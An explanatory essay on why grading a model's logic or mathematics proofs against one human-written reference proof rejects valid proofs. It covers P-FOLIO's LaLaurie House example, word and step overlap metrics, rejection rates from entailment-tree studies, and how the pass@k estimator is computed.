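# Grading a model's proofs against one human proof: the overlap problem and pass@k

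## Why can a correct proof differ from the human proof it is graded against?

Researchers who test language models on logic and mathematics have good reason to grade a model's argument as well as its answer. On a question with three possible answers, a model that guesses is right about a third of the time, and a bad argument can also lead to a right answer. A simple way to grade the argument is to check how closely it matches a proof that a person wrote for the same problem. But a problem usually has many correct proofs, and a dataset often stores only one of them, so a model can reason without a mistake and still fail the comparison.

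Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *P-FOLIO*, knew that a correct proof can differ from the human one when they collected human proofs for about 1,400 logic problems. They sampled up to twenty proofs per problem from a model and gave credit if any of them followed the human's line of argument, a method called pass@k that comes from testing computer code. The usefulness of this score depends on how much two correct proofs of the same problem can differ, and even a small problem allows surprisingly large differences.

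### The LaLaurie House problem

Han and colleagues print one problem together with its full human proof. It starts from five premises, statements that the solver has to accept as true. Lightly reworded, they are:

1. No mansion house stands in an urban area.
2. Every skyscraper is in an urban area.
3. Every creepy haunted house is a mansion house.
4. Every terrifying Halloween building counts as a creepy haunted house.
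5. The LaLaurie House is a creepy haunted house, a terrifying Halloween building, or both.

The conclusion to be tested is that if the LaLaurie House is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, then it is not a mansion house. The solver must answer True if the premises imply this conclusion, False if they imply its negation, and Unknown if they imply neither. The correct answer here is False.

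An "if ... then" statement fails when its first half holds and its second half does not. Han and colleagues take "either ... or" to mean one or the other but not both. To refute the conclusion, then, a solver can show that the house is a creepy haunted house, that it is not a skyscraper, and that it is a mansion house. A short proof does it in seven lines:

- (a) The house is a creepy haunted house or a creepy haunted house (from premises 4 and 5).
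- (b) It is a creepy haunted house (from a).
- (c) It is a mansion house (from b and premise 3).
- (d) It is not in an urban area (from c and premise 1).
- (e) It is not a skyscraper (from d and premise 2).
- (f) It is a creepy haunted house and not a skyscraper (from b and e).
- (g) It is a creepy haunted house, not a skyscraper, and a mansion house (from f and c).

Line (a) looks odd because most people would argue by cases: the house is either creepy already, or terrifying and therefore creepy by premise 4. Han and colleagues did not allow proof by cases, so line (a) instead replaces "terrifying Halloween building" in premise 5 with "creepy", which every such building is by premise 4.

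Each line uses an inference rule, a pattern of argument that never leads from true statements to a false one. Line (e), for instance, uses modus tollens, which lets us infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". If the house were a skyscraper, it would be in an urban area. It is not in an urban area, so it is not a skyscraper.

A reasoning chain, or proof, is a sequence of steps from premises to a conclusion, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A chain is valid when every step follows from the premises or earlier steps and the last step establishes the right conclusion, as in (a) to (g). The reference chain is the human-written proof stored in the dataset, which a grader compares with the model's proof. For the LaLaurie House, the reference chain is nearly twice as long as (a) to (g) and reaches "not a skyscraper" by a different route.

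### How people wrote the problems and the proofs

The problems come from an older dataset with the same first author. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,430 conclusions (1,435 according to its own tables), each paired with one of 487 sets of premises. Students and researchers wrote the stories. Some wrote from scratch, using random Wikipedia pages for ideas, while others filled in logical templates in which letters stood for categories, such as "All M are P". The LaLaurie House problem looks like it came from a template, because its conclusion has the same form as the one in *FOLIO*'s example template, "If a is either a C or a D, then ...".

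The writers also translated every sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with exact symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if". The FOLIO team then ran the formulas through an inference engine, a program that works out whether the premises entail a conclusion, contradict it or leave it open. This checked each truth value but didn't produce a readable argument for it, which P-FOLIO supplied.

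For P-FOLIO, Han and colleagues chose six college or graduate students with a background in first-order logic as annotators, interviewed them and gave them tutorials. For every step, an annotator wrote down the premises used (at most two), the sentence derived from them and the name of the inference rule. Annotators could not use proof by cases or proof by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of the desired result and derives an absurdity. They had to verify any rule outside the standard list with a logic tool before using it, because early in the work they had sometimes come up with rules that seemed right but were wrong. The annotators then worked in pairs to check each other's proofs. The proofs have between 0 and 20 steps; 26% have more than five, and 55 proofs have eleven or more.

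Each problem got one proof from one annotator because proofs took so long to write. Those of up to five steps took five minutes on average, and longer ones took an hour. At those averages, the whole collection took roughly 460 hours to write, and a second proof for every problem would have taken about as long again. In a pilot study, Han and colleagues had noticed that different annotators sometimes gave different proofs for the same problem, though they don't report how often. If two people trained in logic can write different proofs for one problem, it is hard to see why either proof should be the standard for a third solver.

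In 61 of the 226 problems in FOLIO's test set, the conclusion's truth value is Unknown, so no derivation from the premises can prove or refute it. The textbook way to show this is to describe two situations that both fit the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. The guidelines that Han and colleagues print include an instruction for False conclusions (prove the opposite) but none for Unknown ones, so there is even less reason to expect two writers to produce the same argument for an Unknown conclusion.

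### Checking the reference line by line

The table shows the printed proof of the LaLaurie House problem. "Creepy", "terrifying" and "mansion" abbreviate the categories in the premises, an arrow means "if ... then", and the last column gives the result of checking each row against the lines the annotator cited for it.

| Row | Lines cited | Statement, shortened | Does it follow from the lines cited? |
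|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | mansion → not urban | Yes |
| D2 | 2 | not urban → not skyscraper | Yes |
| D3 | 3, D1 | creepy → not urban | Yes |
| D4 | D3, 2 | creepy → not skyscraper | Yes |
| D5 | 4, D4 | terrifying → not skyscraper | Yes |
| D6 | D5, 5 | the house is not a skyscraper, or is terrifying | No: it needs D4 in place of D5 |
| D7 | D6, D4 | the house is not a skyscraper, or is not a skyscraper | No: it needs D5 in place of D4 |
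| D8 | D7 | the house is not a skyscraper | Yes |
| D9 | 5, 4 | the house is creepy, or is creepy | Yes |
| D11 | D10 | the house is creepy | There is no D10; D9 would do |
| D12 | D11, 3 | the house is a mansion | Yes |
| D13 | D8, D11 | the house is creepy and not a skyscraper | Yes |
| D14 | D13, D12 | the house is creepy, a mansion and not a skyscraper | Yes |

Han and colleagues describe this proof as having fourteen steps. It has thirteen rows, and the numbering jumps from D9 to D11.

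The citations for D6 and D7 appear to be swapped. D6 does not follow from D5 and premise 5, because a creepy skyscraper that is not a terrifying Halloween building would satisfy both of them but make D6 false. Exchanging D4 and D5 in the two citations makes both rows valid. Less seriously, the annotator labels D1 and D2 as modus tollens, which takes two premises, but each row only restates one. No later row cites D2, although D4 needs either D2 or the same restatement of premise 2.

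The proof is still valid if the citations are ignored, because every sentence in the table follows from the premises. But a checker that tested each step against only its cited lines would reject the reference proof at D6. Either the cross-checking missed these errors or they were introduced while the paper was being prepared for publication. This is the one proof that Han and colleagues chose to show in full, and one proof is not enough to estimate an error rate for the other 1,429.

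The underlying dataset has more serious faults. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked FOLIO's validation split, the data set aside for checking models during development, by hand. They found wrong logical formulas in 42.5% of its 275 entries. The share of individual sentences that are wrong is lower, about 18% by their own rough estimate, because a whole set of premises counts as one entry and a single wrong sentence makes the whole entry count as wrong. They also corrected 17 truth values, 8.4% of the conclusions. When they tested three models on translating sentences into logic, measured accuracy was 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected formulas than against the originals.

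Those errors lie in formulas and labels, and Brunello and colleagues did not examine P-FOLIO's proofs, but a wrong label can still lead to a wrong proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a FOLIO problem whose wrong truth value may stem from one badly formalized premise, and lists six more with similar issues. An annotator who accepts a wrong truth value has to write an argument for it. A model that reasons correctly on that problem reaches a different truth value, so its proof cannot match the reference.

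### Where two valid proofs part

Six of the seven lines in the short proof also occur in the reference. The exception is (d), that the house is not in an urban area. The annotator established this for creepy haunted houses in general but never stated it of the LaLaurie House. D1 to D7 in the reference have no counterpart in the short proof. So the two proofs overlap a good deal near the end and hardly at all at the start, though both are sound arguments from the same five premises to the same result.

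Some proofs differ only in the order of their steps. The annotator showed that the house is not a skyscraper (D8) before showing that it is creepy (D11), but could have done so in the reverse order. If the faulty citations are repaired and D4 uses D2, the thirteen rows can be arranged in 1,260 orders that place every row after the lines it uses. The short proof has only one possible order because each line after the first uses the one just before it.

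Proofs also vary in the size of their steps. "It's a creepy haunted house, hence a mansion, hence not in a city, hence no skyscraper" puts three steps in one sentence, and few people outside a logic class would write out a step stating that something is "creepy or creepy". The two-premise limit makes P-FOLIO's annotators take small steps, and the guidelines include a reminder to write out even a step that only joins two facts with "and". Han and colleagues put no such limit on the models. In their basic test of proof writing, they asked GPT-4 to reason deductively, show its reasoning and give a truth value, but did not specify a format.

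The proofs differ more fundamentally in strategy. The annotator began with general laws, worked out that no creepy haunted house is a skyscraper, and brought in the LaLaurie House only at D6. The short proof begins with the house and reasons forward from one fact about it. Someone who already knows that the house is creepy can settle the skyscraper question in one step by applying D4. The annotator did not yet have that fact, so handled the two halves of premise 5 separately, which took four steps (D5 to D8).

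The rules for collecting P-FOLIO's proofs barred annotators from other strategies that models can use. A solver might split premise 5 into its two cases. Another might assume that the conclusion is true and infer that the house, being creepy and not a skyscraper, is not a mansion house, which contradicts premise 3. Both arguments are valid, but no annotator could have written either, so a model's proof that uses cases or contradiction will differ in strategy from the P-FOLIO references.

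Finally, two solvers can read the problem differently. Suppose one of them reads "either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house" as allowing both. The first half of the conclusion then holds if the house is creepy, whatever else it is. Lines (a), (b) and (c) are enough to refute the conclusion, and premises 1 and 2 are not needed. The answer is still False, but a grader who assumes the exclusive reading will see a gap because the proof never rules out a skyscraper, a step the inclusive reading doesn't require.

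The LaLaurie problem has the same answer on both readings, but other problems do not. An invented example is the conclusion "the LaLaurie House is either a mansion house or a creepy haunted house". Both halves follow from the premises, so the conclusion is True if "either ... or" allows both and False if it does not.

The FOLIO team had its writers use "either-or" only in the exclusive sense, and the P-FOLIO guidelines have the same rule. Han and colleagues' instruction to GPT-4 does not mention this rule, so the model had to pick a reading without it. Brunello and colleagues list "either ... or" among the recurring ambiguities in their audit, and they marked 17.8% of the FOLIO entries as ambiguous in some way. Their two reviewers, both with coursework in logic, at first disagreed about whether 10.2% of the entries were ambiguous. A model that picks the unintended reading may have reasoned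 correctly about a slightly different problem.

### How fast the variants multiply

One stretch of the short proof is simple enough to count exactly. It leads from "the house is creepy" to "the house is not a skyscraper" by way of three linked implications: creepy → mansion, mansion → not urban, and not urban → not skyscraper (premise 2 turned around). Put the fact and the three implications in a row. A step takes two neighbours and fuses them. A fact and an implication give a new fact, and two implications give a longer implication. After three steps a single statement remains, and there are five ways to get to it:

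| Statement derived on the way | Other statement derived on the way |
|---|---|
| The house is a mansion | The house is not urban |
| Creepy houses are not urban | The house is not urban |
| The house is a mansion | Mansions are not skyscrapers |
| Creepy houses are not urban | Creepy houses are not skyscrapers |
| Mansions are not skyscrapers | Creepy houses are not skyscrapers |

The short proof uses the route in the top row. The two statements in the fourth row are D3 and D4 of the printed reference. All five routes have three steps, use the same premises and end in the same sentence.

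For n implications the number of ways is the nth Catalan number, a sequence familiar from the counting of brackets:

C(n) = (1/(n+1)) × (2n choose n)

where "2n choose n" is the number of ways to pick n things out of 2n. The reason is that the last step always joins a left-hand block, which holds the fact and some number k of the implications, to a right-hand block with the other n − k. The left block can come together in C(k) ways and the right block in C(n − k − 1) ways. Multiplying these and adding up over every k from 0 to n − 1 gives C(n). With C(0) = C(1) = 1 and C(2) = 2, three implications give 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Five implications give 42, and ten give 16,796.

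This count ignores the order in which a writer writes steps that do not depend on each other. In the third row of the table, "the house is a mansion" and "mansions are not skyscrapers" can come in either order, so there are six written versions instead of five. In general there are n factorial, because the writer can close any of the n gaps between neighbours first, then any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. For ten implications that is 3,628,800.

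These numbers measure how many different proofs are possible, but they do not predict how often two solvers will differ. People do not choose among the 16,796 at random, and both people and models probably have a strong habit of starting from the known fact and working forward. A grader who looks only at the general line of argument would also treat many of the variants as the same proof. But the count also leaves out valid proofs, because it covers only a single unbranched chain with no unnecessary steps. Most real problems have side branches and more than one sufficient set of premises, and any proof can include a needless detour and stay valid.

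A single problem can have hundreds of correct proofs, even counting only minimal ones, which have no unnecessary steps. *HOLogicBench* (2026) has 1,379 problems in higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and relations themselves. Its designers looked for multiple minimal proofs because grading against a single reference may penalize correct proofs that differ from it. The problems have 192 reasoning paths on average. This average ranges from about 5 in one category to about 788 in another, although the average depth of reasoning only ranges from 6.3 to 6.9, so depth alone is a poor guide to how many alternatives a proof has. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also supplies an exhaustive set of minimal proofs for every problem. Both teams could find these alternatives because they used formal, machine-checked versions of their problems, whereas P-FOLIO's annotators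 worked by hand and had time for only one proof per problem.

### Validity and matching

A grader can check whether a model's chain is valid, or whether it matches the reference, meaning that it follows the same route. A route is the line of argument a chain takes, apart from its wording and the size of its steps. Validity depends on the chain and the problem, whereas matching depends on the chain and the reference, which a particular annotator wrote under particular rules. Deciding whether two chains share a route is hard, and there is a literature on when two proofs are the same, but under any sensible definition a chain can be valid without matching the reference.

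Comparing a proof with a reference can reject a valid chain, such as the proof by contradiction, and it can also accept an invalid one. Suppose the short proof were the reference and a model wrote: "By premise 5 the house is a creepy haunted house, so it is a mansion, so it is not in an urban area, so it is not a skyscraper, and the conclusion is false." This chain has the same milestones in the same order. But premise 5 leaves open the possibility that the house is only a terrifying Halloween building, and the model never used premise 4 to rule that out. A grader who compares the outlines may well pass this chain, but one who checks the steps will find the error in the first step.

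A proof that doesn't match the reference is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have made a mistake, but it may also have taken another route, read "either ... or" differently, or given a correct proof where the dataset has an error. A match is better evidence of correctness, since a proof that follows a sound argument is probably sound. How much better depends on the quality of the reference and how closely the grader checked individual steps.

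Comparing a model's proofs with human proofs can show whether the model argues as people do, which checking validity cannot. But Han and colleagues offer their pass@k scores as a broader measure, of the quality of the models' chains. Because the scores are based on matching the one human proof, a valid chain that takes another route gets no credit.

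## How often does comparison with one reference reject a valid proof?

In two studies, a program that compared models' proofs with a single human proof rejected between about a fifth and two fifths of the valid ones. The proofs were short explanations of school science, so the figures don't apply directly to logic problems like P-FOLIO's. But in several of the tests the models received exactly the premises the human had used, which should have made it easy to produce the same proof.

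The rejection rate depends on what the grader compares. An overlap metric is any score of similarity between a model's chain and the reference chain. Early metrics were simple programs that counted shared words, facts or steps.

### Shared words

Researchers borrowed the word-counting metrics from machine translation and text summarization. These metrics count n-grams, which are n consecutive words. Precision (P) is the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the model's text. F1 = 2PR/(P + R) is high only when both are high.

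- BLEU, from translation, averages precision over several lengths of n-gram, usually one to four words, and lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the reference.
- ROUGE, from summarization, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- GLEU, in its common sentence-level form, pools all runs of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall.

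Suppose the reference contains the line "The house is not a skyscraper". One model writes "The house is a skyscraper", which is wrong, and another writes "This building cannot be a skyscraper", which is right.

| Score | "The house is a skyscraper" | "This building cannot be a skyscraper" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.26 |
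| GLEU | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The ROUGE figures are F1 scores. The BLEU figures use only single words and word pairs, because standard BLEU would be zero for both sentences, as neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference.

All five scores are higher for the sentence that contradicts the reference. Each word affects the score even less in a long proof, so a proof with one fatal error can score nearly as high as a perfect copy. BLEU was also a poor measure of whether a program works, which helped make pass@k popular for code.

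### Shared facts

A grader can ignore the wording and compare only the facts that each proof cites. The short proof of the LaLaurie House problem and P-FOLIO's printed proof both use all five premises, so the F1 is 1 even though the two proofs take different routes.

The solver who reads "either ... or" as allowing both needs only premises 3, 4 and 5. All three are in the reference, so precision is 1, but recall is 3/5 and F1 drops to 0.75. A valid proof can therefore take a different route without losing marks, but it scores lower if it needs fewer premises than the reference. The metric also doesn't check inferences, so a proof that lists all five premises and then draws an absurd conclusion still gets full marks.

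### Shared steps

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, went further and compared proofs step by step. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 human-written trees that explain the answers to grade-school science questions. A tree starts from known facts (its leaves), combines them into intermediate conclusions and ends in the answer. Writing and reviewing a tree took about 20 minutes on average, and each question has only one tree.

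Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks. In Task 1, the model receives exactly the leaves of the human's tree and has to assemble them into a tree. Task 2 adds 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences, and in Task 3 the model has to find the facts in a large collection. To make automatic scoring possible, they counted only the human's tree and reorderings of it as valid. They thought this was reasonable for Tasks 1 and 2 because a second valid tree seemed unlikely with so few sentences.

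Their scoring program begins by pairing up the conclusions in the two trees. For each conclusion in the model's tree, it collects the leaves that the conclusion rests on, and then finds the conclusion in the reference whose leaves are most similar. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of leaves in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A conclusion that rests on sentences 1 and 2 has a similarity of 2/3 with one that rests on sentences 1, 2 and 3. After the pairing, the program scores leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions separately. A step is correct only if its inputs are exactly those of the paired step in the reference. An intermediate conclusion is correct if BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are, scores the pair above 0.28. The whole tree passes only if every part of it is correct.

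Dalvi and colleagues give a simple example of a valid proof that gets no credit for its steps. The reference has one step, which draws the answer from sentences 1, 2 and 3 together. The model's proof is more detailed. It first combines sentences 1 and 2 into an intermediate conclusion, then combines that conclusion with sentence 3 to get the answer. Both trees are valid and have the same leaves, so the leaf score is 100%. But the reference's only step has three inputs and both of the model's steps have two, so no step matches and the step score is 0%.

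A proof tree can also fail the comparison when its steps are as small as the reference's. The five routes from "the house is creepy" to "the house is not a skyscraper" all have the same leaves. The short proof's forward route gets a step score of one third against two of the other routes and zero against the remaining two, one of which goes through D3 and D4 of P-FOLIO's printed proof.

### How many valid trees failed

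Dalvi and colleagues trained T5, a text-generating model with 11 billion parameters, to write the trees, and called the result EntailmentWriter. On Task 1, it used all the right leaves in 89.4% of the 340 test questions, but only 35.3% of its trees passed as a whole (35.6% in the originally published scores). The researchers then judged 50 randomly chosen Task 1 trees themselves and accepted 58%.

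These two figures give a rough rejection rate. Let V be the share of trees that are valid (58%) and M the share that match the reference (35.6%). Even if every matching tree is valid, the program rejected valid trees making up at least V − M of all trees. As a share of the valid trees, that is at least (V − M)/V = (58 − 35.6)/58, or about 39%.

Because the sample is only 50 trees, sampling error alone means the true share of valid trees could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, which would put the rejection rate between 20% and 50%. Dalvi and colleagues also don't say whether the 50 trees came from the test questions. On the development questions, 42.8% of trees matched, which would make the rejection rate 26%.

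Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made a better-controlled comparison in *METGEN*. They ran three systems on 100 test questions: a smaller EntailmentWriter, a version of it that writes one step at a time, and their own METGEN, which builds a tree from separate modules for different types of inference. Three students judged the trees and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

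| Task | System | Matched the reference | Judged valid | Valid trees rejected (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EntailmentWriter, 11 billion parameters (Dalvi and colleagues) | 35.6% | 58% | 39% |
| 1 | EntailmentWriter, smaller | 35% | 46% | 24% |
| 1 | EntailmentWriter, step by step | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| 1 | METGEN | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| 2 | EntailmentWriter, smaller | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| 2 | EntailmentWriter, step by step | 25% | 35% | 29% |
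| 2 | METGEN | 27% | 39% | 31% |

The metric rejects a larger share of some systems' valid proofs than of others', so it can rank the systems incorrectly. On Task 1, the three systems score almost the same when their trees are matched against the reference, but METGEN is 6 or 7 points ahead when people judge the trees. With 100 questions, some of that lead could be luck, but matching also puts METGEN at a disadvantage unrelated to validity. METGEN always combines exactly two premises, and in 26% of the test questions the reference has a step with three or more, so METGEN cannot match those references even when its trees are valid.

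Matches also become rare as the reference gets longer. On Task 2, the large EntailmentWriter matched 79.3% of the one-step references, 17.9% of the two-step references and none of the 79 references with five or more steps. Models make more mistakes on longer problems, but these problems also have more valid alternative proofs, and the match rate doesn't show how much each contributes. A comparison this strict would therefore be nearly useless for P-FOLIO's longer proofs.

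### Credit for invalid steps

The same program can also give credit for an invalid step. Hong and colleagues show a tree in which the model combined a relevant sentence with an irrelevant one and drew a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The program paired both this conclusion and the tree's final answer with the reference's final answer, and gave the tree a perfect score for intermediate conclusions.

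Hong and colleagues trace this to two flaws in the program. It doesn't penalize pairing two of the model's conclusions with the same reference conclusion, and it counts the final answer as an intermediate conclusion, although the model received that sentence in the question. They also found a bug that inflated the share of trees whose intermediate conclusions were all correct. For the large EntailmentWriter on Task 1, the published figure was 52.9%, and the current version of Dalvi and colleagues' table has 38.5%.

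The tree in this example had a step score of zero, so it still failed as a whole. But a tree with a false conclusion can pass the whole-tree test if its structure is right. When Dalvi and colleagues compared BLEURT with 300 hand-scored pairs of sentences, its specificity was 0.80, meaning it passed about a fifth of the conclusions that people had marked as wrong. If any invalid trees passed this way, the true rejection rates would be higher than those in the table, because fewer of the matches would be valid proofs.

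### Mathematical proofs

Overlap looks much better in a study of mathematical proofs. In *NATURALPROVER*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 on proofs from ProofWiki, a website where volunteers write up theorems. They recruited 15 mathematics students to grade the models' proofs. Each grader read the theorem and its human proof, went through the model's proof step by step, and then rated it from 0 to 5. A proof needed at least 4 to count as correct.

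Welleck and colleagues compared these grades with several overlap metrics, including GLEU and reference F1 (called citation F1 here to avoid confusion), which compares the theorems and definitions that the two proofs cite. The correlation with full-proof correctness was 0.93 for GLEU and 0.85 for citation F1, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

But each correlation rests on only four points, one for each system. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the correlations for the overlap metrics does. The graders had also just read the human proof, which may have made similar proofs look better to them.

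Even if overlap and correctness were perfectly correlated across systems, overlap might be little help in judging a single proof. Suppose four systems get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their proofs right and have average overlap scores of 30, 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is exactly 1, but within each system the valid and invalid proofs could have the same average overlap, so the score wouldn't help pick out the valid ones. Better systems may write more fluently and stay closer to the topic, which raises both overlap and correctness.

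Two of Welleck and colleagues' own systems show that average citation overlap with the human proofs can differ widely while the share of correct proofs stays the same. One system received titles of theorems that a search program had found, and the other received the titles that the human proof cites. The students rated 24% of the test proofs from each system as correct. Citation F1 was 27.1 for the first system and 87.1 for the second, as expected, since the second was given those citations. The second system had a lower percentage of correct steps, 26.3% against 33.6%.

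Welleck and colleagues also include a correct model proof that would score low on an overlap metric. It proves that an even integer plus 5 is odd, and it differs substantially from the ProofWiki proof, which contains an error.

The same study includes an early example of sampling several outputs and scoring them against one reference. Welleck and colleagues gave the model a theorem and the first part of its human proof, and asked for the next step. With a single suggestion, GLEU was 47.9 and citation F1 was 65.5. When they sampled ten suggestions and kept the one with the highest total on the overlap metrics, GLEU rose to 62.1 and citation F1 to 86.9.

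They took this as a sign that people might find the suggestions more useful if they could choose among several. That is plausible, but the test used the human's actual next step to choose, and someone stuck on a proof doesn't have that. The best of ten suggestions will usually beat a single one on the score used to pick it. Students rated 43% of the single suggestions correct but didn't grade the selected ones, so nobody knows whether those were correct more often.

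### P-FOLIO's ROUGE scores

Two years later, Han and colleagues still used word overlap in one of their P-FOLIO experiments. They included up to 60 example problems with human proofs in GPT-4's prompt, then compared its proofs of new problems with human proofs of the same problems. Accuracy here is the share of problems for which GPT-4 gave the right truth value.

| Examples in the prompt | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Accuracy |
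|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 52.7 | 61.5 | 65.2% |
| 5 | 63.9 | 54.2 | 64.1 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 65.8 | 54.9 | 65.9 | 70.7% |
| 20 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 69.6 | 75.3% |
| 40 | 73.7 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 77.4% |
| 60 | 78.2 | 66.3 | 78.1 | 80.6% |

In the first three rows, ROUGE-L exceeds ROUGE-1 by as much as 1.3 points. That is impossible if both use the same settings, because a sequence of words common to two texts can't contain more words than the texts share. Either the settings differed or there is an error. The upward trend is much larger than this discrepancy.

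The examples showed GPT-4 P-FOLIO's house style, which uses one small inference per line, standard phrases, and no proof by cases or contradiction. A model that copied this style without changing its reasoning would get a higher ROUGE score, so a higher score doesn't show that the examples taught GPT-4 to reason more like the annotators.

The rise in accuracy is harder to explain by style, though some of it could come from learning the dataset's conventions. For instance, GPT-4 could have learned from the examples that "either ... or" excludes "both", which would raise its accuracy without improving its reasoning.

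Han and colleagues report checking the proofs by hand only for the prompt without examples. They found faulty reasoning in 10.7% of the proofs that reached the right truth value, so with that prompt GPT-4 got both the answer and the argument right on 58.2% of the problems. Without the same figure for the prompt with 60 examples, we can't tell how much of the 16.6-point rise in ROUGE-L reflects better arguments.

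Another experiment by Han and colleagues gives some support to the idea that a model can learn reasoning from the proofs. They trained Llama 3, a smaller model, on the FOLIO problems with or without the human proofs, then tested it on three other logic datasets. Accuracy was 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher when training included the proofs. P-FOLIO's conventions should matter less on problems that other people designed, so the model probably learned more than those conventions. But the experiment used a different model and a different kind of training, and it measured answers, so it doesn't show that a higher ROUGE score means a better proof.

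### Later graders

Some later work on entailment trees dropped the matching. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, a 2024 paper that reuses EntailmentBank's questions, has GPT-4 score the soundness of each step.

Other work still uses a single reference but replaces word counts with a language model. *LlamaV-o1* (2025), on reasoning about images, uses GPT-4o to compare a model's steps with one stored chain. The stated reason is that scores without a reference can miss a small error that ruins the rest of the argument. But such judges can be too lenient as well as too strict. In a small test, *VERIFY* (2025) found that language models comparing two reasoning paths tended to overrate flawed reasoning that looked similar on the surface.

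The entailment-tree studies still appear to be the most direct measurements of how often strict matching rejects valid proofs. More recent figures come from graders that see a reference solution but may accept a different argument. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) used a grader of this kind on olympiad problems and had a panel of olympiad medalists check 50 of its verdicts. The grader had rejected 2 of the 38 proofs the medalists accepted, or about 5%. For code, *SWE-Cycle* (2026) reports that an evaluator with access to a reference solution rejected at most 0.3% of correct submissions.

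The problems, models and graders all differ from those in the entailment-tree studies, so the change of rule may not account for the whole drop to 5%. But olympiad problems do have more than one solution. Hasan and colleagues had an alternative AI-written proof, checked by people, for 38 of their 57 problems. A program that required the stored proof's steps would probably have rejected nearly all of these alternatives.

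## How is pass@k computed, and what does it assume?

Programs are as hard as proofs to grade by comparison with a reference solution, because two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common. Researchers who test models on code avoided this problem by running the programs. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled outputs passes a test.

### From comparing programs to running them

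In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. Their dataset has 18,356 human-written programs for 677 competition problems, which shows that one problem can have many solutions. They note that text-based scores treat "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" as different, even though they do the same thing when b is either true or false. So they accepted any program that gave the right output on a set of test cases.

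Their system could run a limited number of trials, each of which compiled one candidate program and ran it on some public test cases. It then had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. With 100 trials it succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for its first guess alone (24.6% in one part of the paper, 25.6% in another).

Kulal and colleagues called this the "success rate at B", where B is the budget. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit them with pass@k, but the two measures differ. The SPoC system tried candidates from most to least probable, never repeated one, and in its better versions used compiler errors to decide what to try next. Pass@k uses k independent samples. The SPoC system also had to choose a final program, whereas under pass@k a problem counts as solved if any sample passes.

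Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which check a program's output for a given input. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples (72.3% in the results table).

They also checked whether comparing samples with a reference program would have worked. They computed BLEU, the word-overlap score, for every sample from the largest Codex model, and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so a high BLEU score was weak evidence that a program worked. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, found the same on two problems in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The plots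 cover only six problems in all, and neither team quantified the overlap. But the result is unsurprising, since changing a single character can break a program, while renaming every variable leaves it working.

### The estimator

To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n samples per problem, with n larger than k (they used 200), and counted the number c that passed. They then computed the chance that k samples picked at random from the n, without replacement, would include at least one that passed. The simpler method, drawing only k samples per problem and checking whether any of them passes, is noisier because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1.

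The number of ways to pick k samples is (n choose k). Since n − c samples failed, (n − c choose k) of those selections contain nothing but failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Suppose 3 of 20 samples pass and k is 5. There are 15,504 ways to pick five of the 20 samples, and 6,188 of those selections contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 6,188/15,504, or 60.1%. If fewer than k samples failed, every selection includes a success and the estimate is 100%.

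A simpler formula estimates pass@5 from the observed success rate. Three passes out of 20 give an estimated rate of 15%, so the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.85^5, and the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.85^5, or 55.6%. This is the chance of at least one success when five samples are drawn from the 20 with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

| Samples that passed, out of 20 | Pass@5 without replacement | 1 − (1 − c/n)^5 |
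|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| 6 | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Over many runs, the estimator without replacement averages to the true pass@k, while the simpler formula averages too low. If the model's true success rate is 15%, its true pass@5 is 55.6%. The simpler formula gives this value when three samples pass, and the estimator without replacement gives a higher one. But the number of passes varies between runs. The simpler formula's estimate is 55.6 points lower when no samples pass and only 27.6 points higher when six pass, so it averages 51.8% over many runs, compared with 55.6% for the estimator without replacement.

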